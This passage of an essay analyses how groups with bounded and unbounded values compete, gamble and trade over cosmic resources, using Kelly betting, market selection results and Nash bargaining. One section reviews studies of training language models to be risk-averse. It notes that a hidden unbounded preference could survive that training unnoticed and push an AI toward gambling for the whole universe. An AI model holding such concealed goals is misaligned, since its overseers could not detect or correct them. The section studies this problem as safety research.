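Whether locusts would have an advantage depends on facts about space travel, a subject on which Carlsmith said he was no expert. If ships soon reach a maximum speed and galaxies are easy to defend, burning a galaxy may gain locusts almost nothing. Competition also needn't produce a single best competitor. Carlsmith gave the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

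If groups that want as much as possible did have an advantage, the obvious remedy would be to stop anyone from creating them, or to stop them from growing before it was too late. Carlsmith thought that the best futures probably require a good deal of such prevention, but he found it frightening. It needs a lot of foresight and control, and he compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. It also might not work for ever. Assadi credits Finnveden with pointing out that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet, though Carlsmith guessed that life is so rare that there may be nobody to meet.

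A universe full of locusts might still have value by some groups' standards. Locusts would probably be highly intelligent, since they have to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and Carlsmith thought it an open question whether that would make them conscious. A linear group that wants happy lives might therefore get something even after losing all its galaxies, while a satiable group that wants its own members to live well would get nothing.

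### Staking everything on a good bet

Groups can also lose their shares by gambling. Suppose a linear group has 2 million galaxies, or 0.01% of the affectable universe. It can repeatedly bet as many of them as it likes, with a 60% chance of doubling its stake and a 40% chance of losing it. If it bets everything each time, its expected holdings grow by 20% per round, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, over ten rounds. But it loses everything unless it wins all ten bets, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

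The standard alternative comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly was studying communication, and imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while it is still possible to bet on them. The wire is unreliable, so each message is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. If the gambler always bets a fraction b of the available money, each win multiplies it by 1 + b and each loss by 1 − b. Over a long series of bets, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows at an average rate of

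q·log(1 + b) + p·log(1 − b)

per bet. This is highest when q/(1 + b) = p/(1 − b), which gives

b = 2q − 1.

With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should bet 20% each time, and wealth then typically grows by about 2% a round. Other stakes give very different results over 100 rounds:

| Fraction bet each time | Average final wealth, as a multiple of the starting amount | Final wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
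|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

The average rises with the size of the bet, because a few extremely lucky gamblers make up for all the others. But the typical gambler who bets 40% slowly loses money despite favourable odds. Kelly proved that a gambler who bets the fraction 2q − 1 will, with probability 1, eventually get ahead of anyone who always bets a different fraction, and stay ahead.

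Kelly's rule doesn't depend on how much the gambler values money. It works because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so luck averages out. In Kelly's example of a case where the rule doesn't apply, the gambler's wife lets him bet only one dollar a week and not reinvest his winnings. He should then bet the whole dollar each time on whatever has the highest expected return. Kelly also accepted that if the game ends after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

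A linear group can therefore bet everything for ten rounds without being inconsistent. By its own standards, a 0.6% chance of 2 billion galaxies is worth six times as much as keeping the 2 million it has, even though it will very probably disappear. A satiable group that needs one galaxy should never bet that galaxy to gain more, but it can bet its surplus without risking what it needs. It could set that galaxy aside and use Kelly's rule for the rest, which would typically let it keep up with other careful gamblers.

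### Limits of the gambling analogy

The first difficulty with applying Kelly's rule to the universe is that winnings are limited. If the linear group started with 0.01% of all galaxies and bet everything each round, 13 wins in a row would give it 82%, and it couldn't double its holdings again. Its chance of getting that far is 0.13%. With Kelly's rule, it would typically take about 460 rounds to go from 0.01% to the whole universe, if the same bets were always available. A linear group with that much time should therefore bet carefully too, since it would expect to end up with nearly everything instead of about a thousandth of it. It has reason to bet everything only when there are few rounds left or the limit is very far away.

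The bets won't always be available. When the total is fixed, somebody else has to lose whatever the group wins, so not everyone can have a 60% chance of winning. In a contest between equals, each has a 50% chance, and a group following Kelly's rule would bet nothing.

Groups with the same linear value can also reduce their risk by pooling their winnings. Suppose 1,000 such groups have 2,000 galaxies each, and each bets everything on its own independent contests for ten rounds. On average, six groups survive with 2 million galaxies each. The total devoted to their shared value therefore rises about sixfold, even though nearly all the groups are ruined, and the chance that none survives is only 0.2%. If the groups instead pool their winnings and divide them equally after every round, all 1,000 will almost certainly survive and together end up with five to eight times what they started with.

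None of this helps if every bet depends on the same event. In a single war between two alliances, all 1,000 groups could lose at once.

### Which investors survive?

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds are prices, which depend on what everyone else does. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review research on who survives in such conditions. In their own 1992 result, traders follow rules for how much of their wealth to save and how to divide it among assets. If one trader saves at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divides the savings according to the true probability of each outcome, and nobody else does as well, that trader eventually owns everything.

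This trader acts as if value grew with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling is equally good. That value is neither linear nor satiable. In the 1992 model, traders could be perfectly rational in pursuing some other value and still lose all their wealth to people whose rules no rational investor would follow. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes a related finding that once most investors use Kelly's rule and prices have adjusted, no other strategy grows wealth as fast.

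Taken alone, these results suggest that both linear and satiable groups would eventually lose out to groups with logarithmic values. But in later work that Blume and Easley describe, survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. This result assumes that traders choose how much to save, that the total amount of resources stays within bounds, and that markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims to resources in every possible future.

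To see why beliefs matter so much, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, but Ben thinks the coin is fair. Ann is sure that about 60% of tosses will be heads in the long run, and Ben is just as sure that about 50% will. Ben is therefore happy to trade away his claims in futures with 60% heads for more in futures with 50%. About 60% of the tosses do land heads, so Ann ends up owning everything.

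This is better news for a cautious group, which could survive indefinitely if it was as patient and well informed as its rivals. But the theorem assumes that people always want at least a little more and badly want to avoid having nothing, so it doesn't strictly cover a linear group or one that wants nothing beyond its satiation point. Markets are also unlikely to be complete in a contest for the universe, since nobody can rely on a rival to pay what it promised after winning a war. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets even well-informed traders can end up with nothing. For example, if overoptimistic buyers push up asset prices, sensible traders may decide to consume more and save less.

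Another result in their survey, by Dutta and Radner, points to a risk for satiable groups. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, because it does better to pay any excess to its owners. But a long enough run of bad luck will bankrupt any firm with a limited reserve. A group that gives away everything above a fixed amount takes the same risk, and over billions of years it should expect some very long runs of bad luck.

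### Recklessness

The gambles so far have risked only the gambling group's own resources, but some gambles put everyone's at risk. Christiano listed recklessness among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Suppose a group with 1% of the universe could double its share by rushing out a technology with a 10% chance of destroying everything. A linear group that doesn't care what the others do with their resources would go ahead, because 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, nearly twice the 0.01 it has now. The satiable group would refuse, because its score would fall from 1 to 0.9. A linear group that already owned more than 90% of the universe would also refuse.

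Things would get worse if other groups copied the reckless one. If all 100 groups rushed out equally dangerous technologies, they couldn't all double their shares, so each would still have 1%. The chance that anything survived would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

Groups without linear values can be reckless too. Carlsmith noted that groups that reflect less may gain an advantage even when they are making a mistake by their own standards. A satiable group that failed to think about the danger might take the gamble to gain galaxies it didn't need. A more careful group can't protect itself through caution and good defences alone, because it has to stop the others from taking the gamble.

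## Do values stay satiable once their holders are very rich?

The groups compared so far each want one thing, and what they want doesn't change as they get richer. But most people want several things. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable home may also care slightly about a goal that no amount of money could complete, and if they become rich enough, they can end up spending nearly all of their money on that goal.

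Suppose Clara spends x dollars a year on herself and gives y dollars to a charity that does as much good with each extra dollar as with the one before. The value of her year is

x/(x + 50,000) + y/5,000,000.

The first part levels off at 1, and $50,000 takes her halfway. The second part never levels off, but it starts out weak. The first dollar Clara spends on herself is worth a hundred times as much to her as a dollar given away. Each further dollar on herself adds less, according to the formula 50,000/(x + 50,000)², and at $450,000 it adds exactly as much as a dollar to the charity. She therefore keeps everything up to $450,000 and gives away the rest:

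| Yearly income | Spent on herself | Given away | Fraction given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $500,000 | $450,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| $1 million | $450,000 | $550,000 | 55% |
| $10 million | $450,000 | $9.55 million | 95.5% |
| $1 billion | $450,000 | $999.55 million | 99.96% |

Anyone who knew Clara on $50,000 a year would think her wants were satiable. Her attitude to risk also changes as the sums grow. She would choose a certain $100,000 a year over an even chance of $300,000 a year or nothing, because the certain income scores 0.67 and the gamble 0.43. If every sum were a thousand times larger, she would take the gamble, which would score 30 against 21 for the certain income, even though losing would leave her with no money. Economists call values like hers quasilinear, because they are linear in one of the things she can buy.

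### How much does the linear part weigh?

A group can spend its resources like a linear group and still be nearly satisfied. If its first galaxy provides 90% of the possible value and the other 10% is linear in resources, a 1% share of the universe gives it 90.1% of the possible value. The group would devote every galaxy after the first to its linear goal, but it would risk losing everything in a war for the universe only if it had more than a 90% chance of winning. If the weights were reversed, the same share would give it 10.9% of the possible value, and an 11% chance of winning would be enough for it to take that risk.

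The first group's linear concern has to be so weak that each extra galaxy matters only one 180-billionth as much as the first, because there are 20 billion galaxies to add up. Clara's concern for her charity is far stronger. With a trillion dollars a year, she would get a value of 200,000 from the charity and less than 1 from everything she bought for herself. A linear concern that has little effect in ordinary life will therefore usually outweigh everything else on a cosmic scale, unless it eventually levels off too.

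### What abundance favours

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who make society's decisions after advanced AI arrives to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. As people get richer, their self-interested wants are usually satisfied quickly, and their altruistic ones more slowly or never. One might therefore hope that people with even a weak wish to do good would end up devoting almost all their spending to it, as Clara does.

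Moorhouse and MacAskill accept about half of this argument. They think that if people deliberately decide how to use the universe, most of it will go to whichever preferences level off most slowly. But those preferences needn't be altruistic. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, or build more and more shrines to themselves, knowing the shrines benefit nobody. People who want to outdo a rival can also use any amount of resources. Some people may be devoted to an ideology they never examine.

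When somebody has two linear wants, all their extra money goes to the stronger one, even if it is only slightly stronger. Suppose Clara also likes owning land, and each dollar's worth adds 1/4,900,000 to the value of her year, however much land she already has. That is 2% more than a dollar given to the charity adds. She would then spend everything above about $445,000 on land and give nothing away. So even if wealth does make people's wants linear, a small altruistic concern may still get nothing.

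### What billionaires do with their money

There is little sign so far that wealth makes people more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of billionaires at around $16 trillion. With a 5% real return, billionaires could spend $800 billion a year without reducing that wealth. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Richer people in general hardly give a larger proportion than poorer people, and within rich countries they may give a smaller one.

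These figures are good evidence that the typical billionaire isn't like Clara, who would give away more than 99.9% of a billion-dollar income. They are much weaker evidence of what the other 94% is for. Some billionaires may be reinvesting it to give more later, and others may simply like controlling large companies. The average would also be 6% if 6% of billionaires gave away everything and the rest gave nothing. There is also a selection effect, because people who give their money away early are less likely to become or remain billionaires.

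Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the figures as only weak evidence that much greater wealth wouldn't raise the fraction people spend on altruism. They add that future technology may offer better ways to spend money on oneself. But figures on altruism don't show whether rich people's wants are linear. A billionaire who reinvests every dollar and always wants more may have values just as linear as those of a philanthropist who gives everything away.

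### How much money do people say they want?

Values might stay satiable because many people's goals need few resources. Somebody who wants to raise a family or master a craft can do it on one planet, and a second galaxy wouldn't help. Their moral views may have a limit too, and MacAskill thinks common sense would put it very low on a cosmic scale. Someone whose personal and moral wants both stop there has no linear concern for wealth to bring out, however rich they become.

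In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people on six continents how much money they would need for their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, the largest of which would have made them the richest person in the world. In CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the researchers report that fewer than a quarter chose $100 billion and that most chose $10 million or less. According to the University of Exeter, $10 million or less was enough for most people in 86% of the countries, and in some countries the figure was as low as $1 million.

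Giving $10 million to each of eight billion people would take $80 quadrillion, about 200 times the world's present wealth. The world's wealth would exceed that amount after doubling eight times.

The survey is less informative about what people would do with wealth beyond that. Its question was about the respondent's own life, so Clara might have named a modest sum without mentioning the charity. People were presumably also thinking of what money can buy now, which doesn't include a thousand years of bliss. And choosing $100 billion doesn't show whether someone's wants are unlimited, since that is only 0.025% of the world's wealth.

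### Do people think a larger good future is better?

A more direct test is to ask people about the size of a good future. *The Long-Term Future: An Attitude Survey*, which a researcher ran for a book MacAskill was planning, asked 403 college-educated people in the United States to compare two civilisations that each last a million years. One has ten billion people in every generation and the other has one billion. The people are equally happy in both, and neither civilisation has problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. Respondents answered on a scale from 1, a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, to 7, a strong preference for the larger.

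The average response was 3.56, which slightly favoured the smaller civilisation. Of the 403 respondents, 125 were indifferent, 74 strongly preferred the smaller civilisation and 34 strongly preferred the larger. This is surprising because everyone had just read a passage arguing that a larger population is better.

Many respondents seem not to have accepted the question's assumptions. The 74 who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation most often said that it would have more resources or be less crowded, although the question ruled out such problems. Commenters suggested comparing populations of two and three billion, both well below today's, so that respondents would be less likely to think of overcrowding. One pointed out that "equally happy" doesn't specify how happy, and that somebody who expects a few people in any population to suffer terribly might coherently prefer fewer people.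 The researcher replied that the written answers showed little sign of this reasoning.

Respondents were more favourable to settling other solar systems, with an average of 4.71 out of 7. Of the 75 who were strongly in favour, 35 mentioned discovery or how amazing it would be, 28 mentioned survival, and only one said that more people would get to exist. People who want humanity to spread for the first two reasons might be satisfied with a small part of the galaxy.

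The economist Dean Spears also used questionnaires to study whether people think a larger population living good lives is better. Answers varied between people and depended on the numbers and wording of the question.

Neither result measures how many people have linear values. Somebody who strongly prefers ten billion people to one billion may think the larger civilisation is ten times as good, or only slightly better. One could find out by offering a choice between the smaller civilisation for certain and a 20% chance of the larger one, with extinction otherwise. Someone with linear values would take the gamble, because it gives an average of two billion people per generation. The answers would still only show what people think now, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that reflection aided by superintelligent AI might make linear views much more common.

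### Are AI systems satiable?

Some of the groups competing for the future may consist of AI systems, whose attitudes to resources are easier to test and change. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve language models choose between investments described by the average and spread of their returns. All were risk averse, to different degrees. Their preferences weren't entirely stable, since moving an option within the list or adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Buchanan and Foster also trained a chosen attitude to risk into one model quite precisely.

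A model that picks cautious investments doesn't necessarily want resources for itself, and if it does, it doesn't necessarily want only a few. But MacAskill thinks its caution could matter a great deal. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview summary, AI systems are already somewhat risk averse after their initial training, because humans are. By a theorem of the economist Matthew Rabin, even slight caution about small sums then implies enormous caution at cosmic scales.

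The inference works only if the agent's caution doesn't fade as it gets richer. Clara would refuse an even chance of winning $11,000 or losing $10,000 if she earned $50,000 a year, but she would accept it if she earned $1 million. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends a kind of value function that keeps caution constant, 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth and a larger α means more caution. If the AI already has b dollars, an extra x dollars brings the value to 1 − e^(−αb)·e^(−αx). The factor e^(−αb) is the same for every option, so the AI's existing wealth never changes which option is best. An AI with this value function that refused Clara's bet would refuse it at any level of wealth, and would also refuse to stake $80,000 on a coin toss that could win it the whole universe.

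According to the proposal, these preferences look unwise, but a sophisticated AI would have no obvious reason to abandon them. They satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so no rival could drain the AI's wealth by offering it a series of trades that it wants to accept. The chance to repeat a gamble also gives the AI no reason to change, because if it dislikes one gamble, it also dislikes taking a thousand independent gambles of the same kind.

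### Can training make them satiable?

Training a model to be cautious with small gambles only partly carries over to very large ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously at low stakes, then tested it at astronomical ones. The untrained model chose the safe option 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran to 39%. The effect extended at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues don't consider it consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. The untrained model's 2% rate also suggests that any mild caution models learn from human writing may disappear when the stakes are high.

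In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried training a model by describing the attitude they wanted instead of giving examples of correct choices. They wrote first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave them to a copy of the model that acted as a teacher. A second copy, without the statements, learned to respond as the teacher would in 960 open-ended situations. None of these situations resembled the test questions, which were menus of gambles with exact odds.

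In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, the model loses everything. The second gamble gains almost 50 times as much on average, but the first scores higher under the target value function.

Two Gemma models learned to choose almost as their teachers did, while two Qwen models improved much less. But on questions in unfamiliar forms, the best versions of the Qwen models were right 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the benchmark's own low-stakes questions. For Gemma, the versions trained on those low-stakes questions did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious in one test and turned down every favourable gamble.

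As a side effect, training made all four models more inclined to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. An AI with that preference would save less than its rivals and could lose some of its share of resources to them. The models' expressed desire for wealth hardly changed, so Dhoot and colleagues seem to have altered which risks the models take more than how much wealth they want.

A small linear concern, like Clara's for her charity, could survive this sort of training without anyone noticing. Suppose an AI ends up with the value function

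u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) + w/1,000,000,000.

For an AI with no money, the last term adds only a ten-millionth to the value of a dollar. The AI would rather have a 51% chance of $1,000 than a 50% chance of $100,000, as its developers intended. But it would prefer a 50% chance of $100 million to either of these, and it would prefer a 50% chance of the whole universe to any modest payment. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, which wouldn't reveal the problem. Hypothetical questions about astronomical stakes might reveal it, if the AI's answers matched how it would act.

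In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of the proposal's authors wrote that it is hard to be confident that any safety property of a badly misaligned AI would carry over to such different circumstances, but that the training is likely enough to work to be worth pursuing.

### If most groups become linear

Suppose 100 groups each control 1% of the universe. If 90 of them are satiable and 10 are linear, the 90 can each score 1 and the others about 0.01, for an average of 0.90. If great wealth makes all 100 linear, and they want entirely different things, the average falls to 0.01, even though each group still has its 1%. The average falls much less if the groups' linear concerns are so weak that one galaxy still gives them most of what they want.

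Altruists would also become a smaller minority among linear groups. Cosmic-scale values are now rare, and altruistic people are the most likely to hold them, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to change as other people get richer and reflect more. They roughly guess that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences, about 10 in N of those with approximately linear preferences will be altruists. For example, if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of people with linear values.

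If all altruists have linear values, this guess implies that one person in ten has such values. If half of all people came to have linear values, altruists would be only one in 500 of the people who hold them. Altruists also disagree about what is good, so any particular altruistic view would have even fewer supporters.

With fixed shares and no trade, the altruists in this example control 0.1% of resources no matter how many other people become linear. The number of other linear groups matters once satiable groups start deciding what to do with galaxies they don't need, because every linear group will want those galaxies.

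## What can groups with different kinds of values gain by trading?

Satiable groups may own billions of galaxies they have no use for, while linear groups want as many as they can get, so both could benefit from trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, gives an example. Suppose most people have common-sense moral views, on which a flourishing civilisation of modest size achieves most of the possible value, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way while the utilitarians filled every other accessible galaxy with as much wellbeing as possible. The majority would get nearly everything it wanted, and the utilitarians would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. In another version, from Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, environmentalists keep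 the Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

Share-preserving competition wouldn't produce the division in the example by itself, since a majority that started with 90% of the galaxies would keep them. The majority would have to hand over nearly everything it owns.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could bring this about, even if one group is much smaller than the other. They compare the smaller group to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The collector owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could buy most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have the money.

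### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord named this kind of exchange in *Moral Trade* (2015), which defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about, and both think the deal is worth it.

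People with opposed aims can also trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both would rather agree to give the money to Oxfam.

Ord compares every possible deal with the default, which is what would happen without a trade. Neither party will freely accept a deal it considers worse than the default. The most desirable of the acceptable deals are Pareto optimal, meaning no other option is better for one party and at least as good for the other. If no simple deal beats the default for both parties, they may be able to toss a coin between two deals or add a side payment.

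The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to help with the first problem by making iron-clad contracts possible. But a contract can't establish what someone would have done without it. This could be a serious problem for a satiable group with galaxies to sell, since a buyer may suspect that the group will eventually give them away.

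### A bargain over one galaxy

Bargaining theory offers several ways to predict or recommend a deal. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is its improvement over its disagreement point, which is what it gets if the parties fail to agree.

Suppose a satiable group and a linear group each hold 10 billion galaxies. The satiable group wants only its home galaxy, which the linear group holds. Without a deal, the satiable group scores 0 and the linear group scores 0.5.

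Now suppose the satiable group gets its home galaxy and keeps x others. Its gain is 1, whatever x is. The linear group has all the remaining galaxies, so the product of the gains is

1 × (0.5 − (1 + x)/20,000,000,000).

This is largest when x is 0. The satiable group gets its home galaxy and the linear group gets the other 19,999,999,999 galaxies, so both score 1 or very nearly 1.

The satiable group can reasonably trade ten billion galaxies for one, because it has no use for the ten billion. Any that it kept would be wasted by both groups' standards.

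The linear group could drive a harder bargain by offering only a 10% chance of the home galaxy in return for everything else. The satiable group would prefer this to no deal, because 0.1 is better than 0. The Nash solution rules out this offer, though a ruthless negotiator might still make it. Cutting the chance from 100% to 10% would take away nine-tenths of the satiable group's gain but save the linear group only nine-tenths of one galaxy on average.

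### When a satiable group already has enough

If the satiable group's own half includes its home galaxy, it scores 1 without any deal. No trade can improve on that, so its gain is always 0. The product of the two groups' gains is then also 0, and all deals tie under the Nash solution. The linear group wants the satiable group's other 9,999,999,999 galaxies but has nothing to offer for them, so they might stay empty forever.

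The satiable group will trade its surplus only if it wants something else, even slightly, and that might be security. Suppose it has a 5% chance of losing its home to an attacker, and a linear neighbour could reduce this to 1% by promising to help defend it. If the satiable group traded its surplus for the promise, its expected value would rise from 0.95 to 0.99, and the neighbour's would rise from 0.5 to almost 1. But the neighbour would then own nearly everything, so the satiable group should keep enough galaxies to defend itself unless the contract is certain to be enforced.

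Moorhouse and MacAskill list other differences that could support trade even between technologically mature groups. Some groups may want rocky planets at the right distance from a star, or a beautiful region of space, while others don't care where their resources are. Groups may also differ in how soon they want resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine groups bargaining before anyone settles space widely, so they would be trading claims to galaxies nobody had reached. People who care mainly about their own lifetimes could sell such claims for resources they can use now, and a patient linear group would be glad to buy them.

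Groups can also gain from trade when their attitudes to risk differ. Even a very advanced society may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a small satiable group has claims to three galaxies, each with an independent 50% chance of being unsettled. It has an 87.5% chance of getting the one galaxy it needs. A linear group could offer it a galaxy that is certainly unsettled in exchange for all three claims. The satiable group's score would rise from 0.875 to 1, and the linear group would give up one galaxy for an average of 1.5.

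A weakly held ideal may be the most important of these possibilities, because a group with a huge surplus can trade all of it for something it hardly cares about. Suppose 99% of what the satiable group wants is its home, and the other 1% is decent treatment for digital workers everywhere. The linear group doesn't care about the workers, and treating them decently would reduce what it gets from each galaxy by 5%. If it agrees to treat them decently in return for the satiable group's surplus, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the satiable group's rises from 0.99 to 1.

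The ideal might simply be a slight preference for one group's projects over another's. In the earlier case of 90 satiable groups and 10 linear ones with equal shares, each linear group scores about 0.1 if the satiable groups divide their surplus equally among the linear groups. If the satiable groups all like one linear group's plans slightly better and give it everything, that group scores about 0.91 and the other nine stay at 0.01. The favored group could be altruistic, but it could also be one that builds handsome monuments.

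### Can a small group buy a universe without torture?

A group that wants no torture anywhere could try offering the other groups galaxies in exchange for giving up torture. If it has 200 million galaxies and cares only about preventing torture, it can offer about 2 million to each of the other 99 groups. A group that also had 200 million would then have 1% more. Any group that would lose less than that by giving up torture should accept.

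But the deal is worthless unless all 99 groups accept, so once 98 have agreed, the last can demand far more than the others received. Groups with no interest in torture could also pretend to have one, and the buyer couldn't tell.

Some might even take it up so that others will pay them to stop. Ord gives the example of someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to give it up. Ord doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers that they thought made things worse. That seems right for Victoria, who can keep her money, but it is less reassuring for a group that loses everything it wants if one other group refuses.

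In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described someone with undemanding values, who wants their own "neck of the woods" to go well and the rest of the future to avoid anything morally repugnant. Such a person might be confident of getting both, perhaps through trade. Moorhouse thinks views like this may be less tenable than they first appear, though not "totally doomed".

### Two linear groups

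If two linear groups want different things, each loses value with every galaxy it gives up. Suppose each has half of the universe and sees no value in what the other produces. Each scores 0.5, and transferring a galaxy raises one group's score by as much as it lowers the other's.

Groups with different kinds of values can both gain from trade only if some use of resources is good by both groups' standards. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, hedonists care only about bliss, while another group cares mainly about wisdom. The two groups might create a shared society of people who are both very blissful and very wise, instead of dividing the universe between them. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good.

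How good does the hybrid have to be? Suppose that, per unit of resources, it gives group A a fraction a of the value of A's own best use, and gives group B a fraction b of the value of B's. A contributes an amount p of its resources to the hybrid and B contributes q. A gives up p and receives a(p + q), while B gives up q and receives b(p + q). Their gains are

A: a(p + q) − p

B: b(p + q) − q

and the two gains add up to (a + b − 1)(p + q). If both groups gain, this total must be positive, so a + b must be greater than 1.

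This is also enough. When a + b is greater than 1, there is a gap between 1 − b and a. If A's fraction of the joint contribution lies in that gap, both groups come out ahead. The condition doesn't depend on how large their shares are, as long as each has something to contribute. For two groups with half of the universe each, the results are:

| Value of the hybrid to A | Value of the hybrid to B | Sum | Best equal gain from a score of 0.5 |
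|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Both rise to 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.04 | Both rise to about 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | None |

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that good hybrids are common, because they expect the vast majority of possible experiences to produce less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones. A hybrid that falls below half on both views can't meet the condition. For example, if the best thing for hedonists is a tiny computer that feels bliss and does nothing else, making it wise as well could use up most of its resources.

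Groups whose values look similar may have less to gain from trading with each other than with groups whose values look different. Suppose Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods, and neither sees any value in a ceremony that honours both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can probably each make a better deal with Claudia than with each other.

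The uneven hybrid in the table is more plausible. It requires only that A can change its best use of resources slightly, losing 1% of the value, in a way that gives B a little of what B wants. For instance, if B wanted as many minds as possible to appreciate mathematics, the bliss computers might spend a small part of their capacity contemplating it. But the gain is also small, and both groups would still miss nearly half of what they want.

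Linear groups have much more to gain if the alternative to a deal is worse than a peaceful division. If they would otherwise fight a war or run a race that destroyed half of all galaxies, each would score 0.25, and agreeing to split the universe would double each score to 0.5. Like Rebecca and Christopher, they would benefit from not using resources against each other, even if they had nothing else in common.

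### Bargaining before or after people grow rich

The same groups might reach very different deals at different times. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who want a few things urgently and others only slightly might get most of what they want from an early bargain that secures the urgent things. Once they are rich, they have only the linear part of what they want left to bargain for.

A Nash bargain shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a mixed group gets 90% of the possible value from its first galaxy and the other 10% in proportion to its share of the remaining galaxies. It bargains over the whole universe with a group that has purely linear values, and if they can't agree, neither gets any galaxies.

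If they bargain early, the mixed group starts with nothing. Let x be the fraction of the remaining galaxies that it receives in addition to its first one. Then the product of the gains is very nearly

(0.9 + 0.1x)(1 − x).

The product of the two groups' gains is largest when x is 0, so the mixed group takes one galaxy and scores 0.9, and the linear group takes the rest and scores almost 1. If they bargain late, when the mixed group already has its first galaxy, its gain is only 0.1x. The product is then 0.1x(1 − x), which is largest when x is one half. Compared with bargaining early, the mixed group's score rises slightly to 0.95, while the linear group loses half the universe and its score falls to 0.5.

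The effect depends on what happens without a deal. If competition would have given each group half of the universe anyway, the mixed group would expect 0.95, so it wouldn't trade its share for one galaxy, however early the linear group made the offer.

Early bargaining has another possible advantage. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection. People might therefore be more willing now to let some widely endorsed process of reflection guide decisions than after they had finished reflecting and knew which side they were on. The same ignorance makes an early deal risky, because someone might sell galaxies they later want badly.

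### Threats

A group that refuses one of the trades described so far is no worse off than if it had never been offered, but a group that refuses to give in to a threat can be. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

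This resembles the deal between Victoria and Paul, who also changes how he treats animals in return for something. But Paul eats meat because he finds it convenient, whereas Alice would mistreat the animals only because Bob minds.

A threat can benefit whoever makes it, even if nobody carries it out, because it changes the disagreement point. Suppose Alice and Bob have linear values and half of the universe each, so both score 0.5. Alice could lower Bob's score by 0.3 by giving up 0.01 of her own. If both expect her to do this unless they reach a deal, the disagreement point moves to 0.49 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob. The Nash solution then gives Alice about 65% of the universe and Bob about 35%. If neither could make threats, their shares would have stayed equal.

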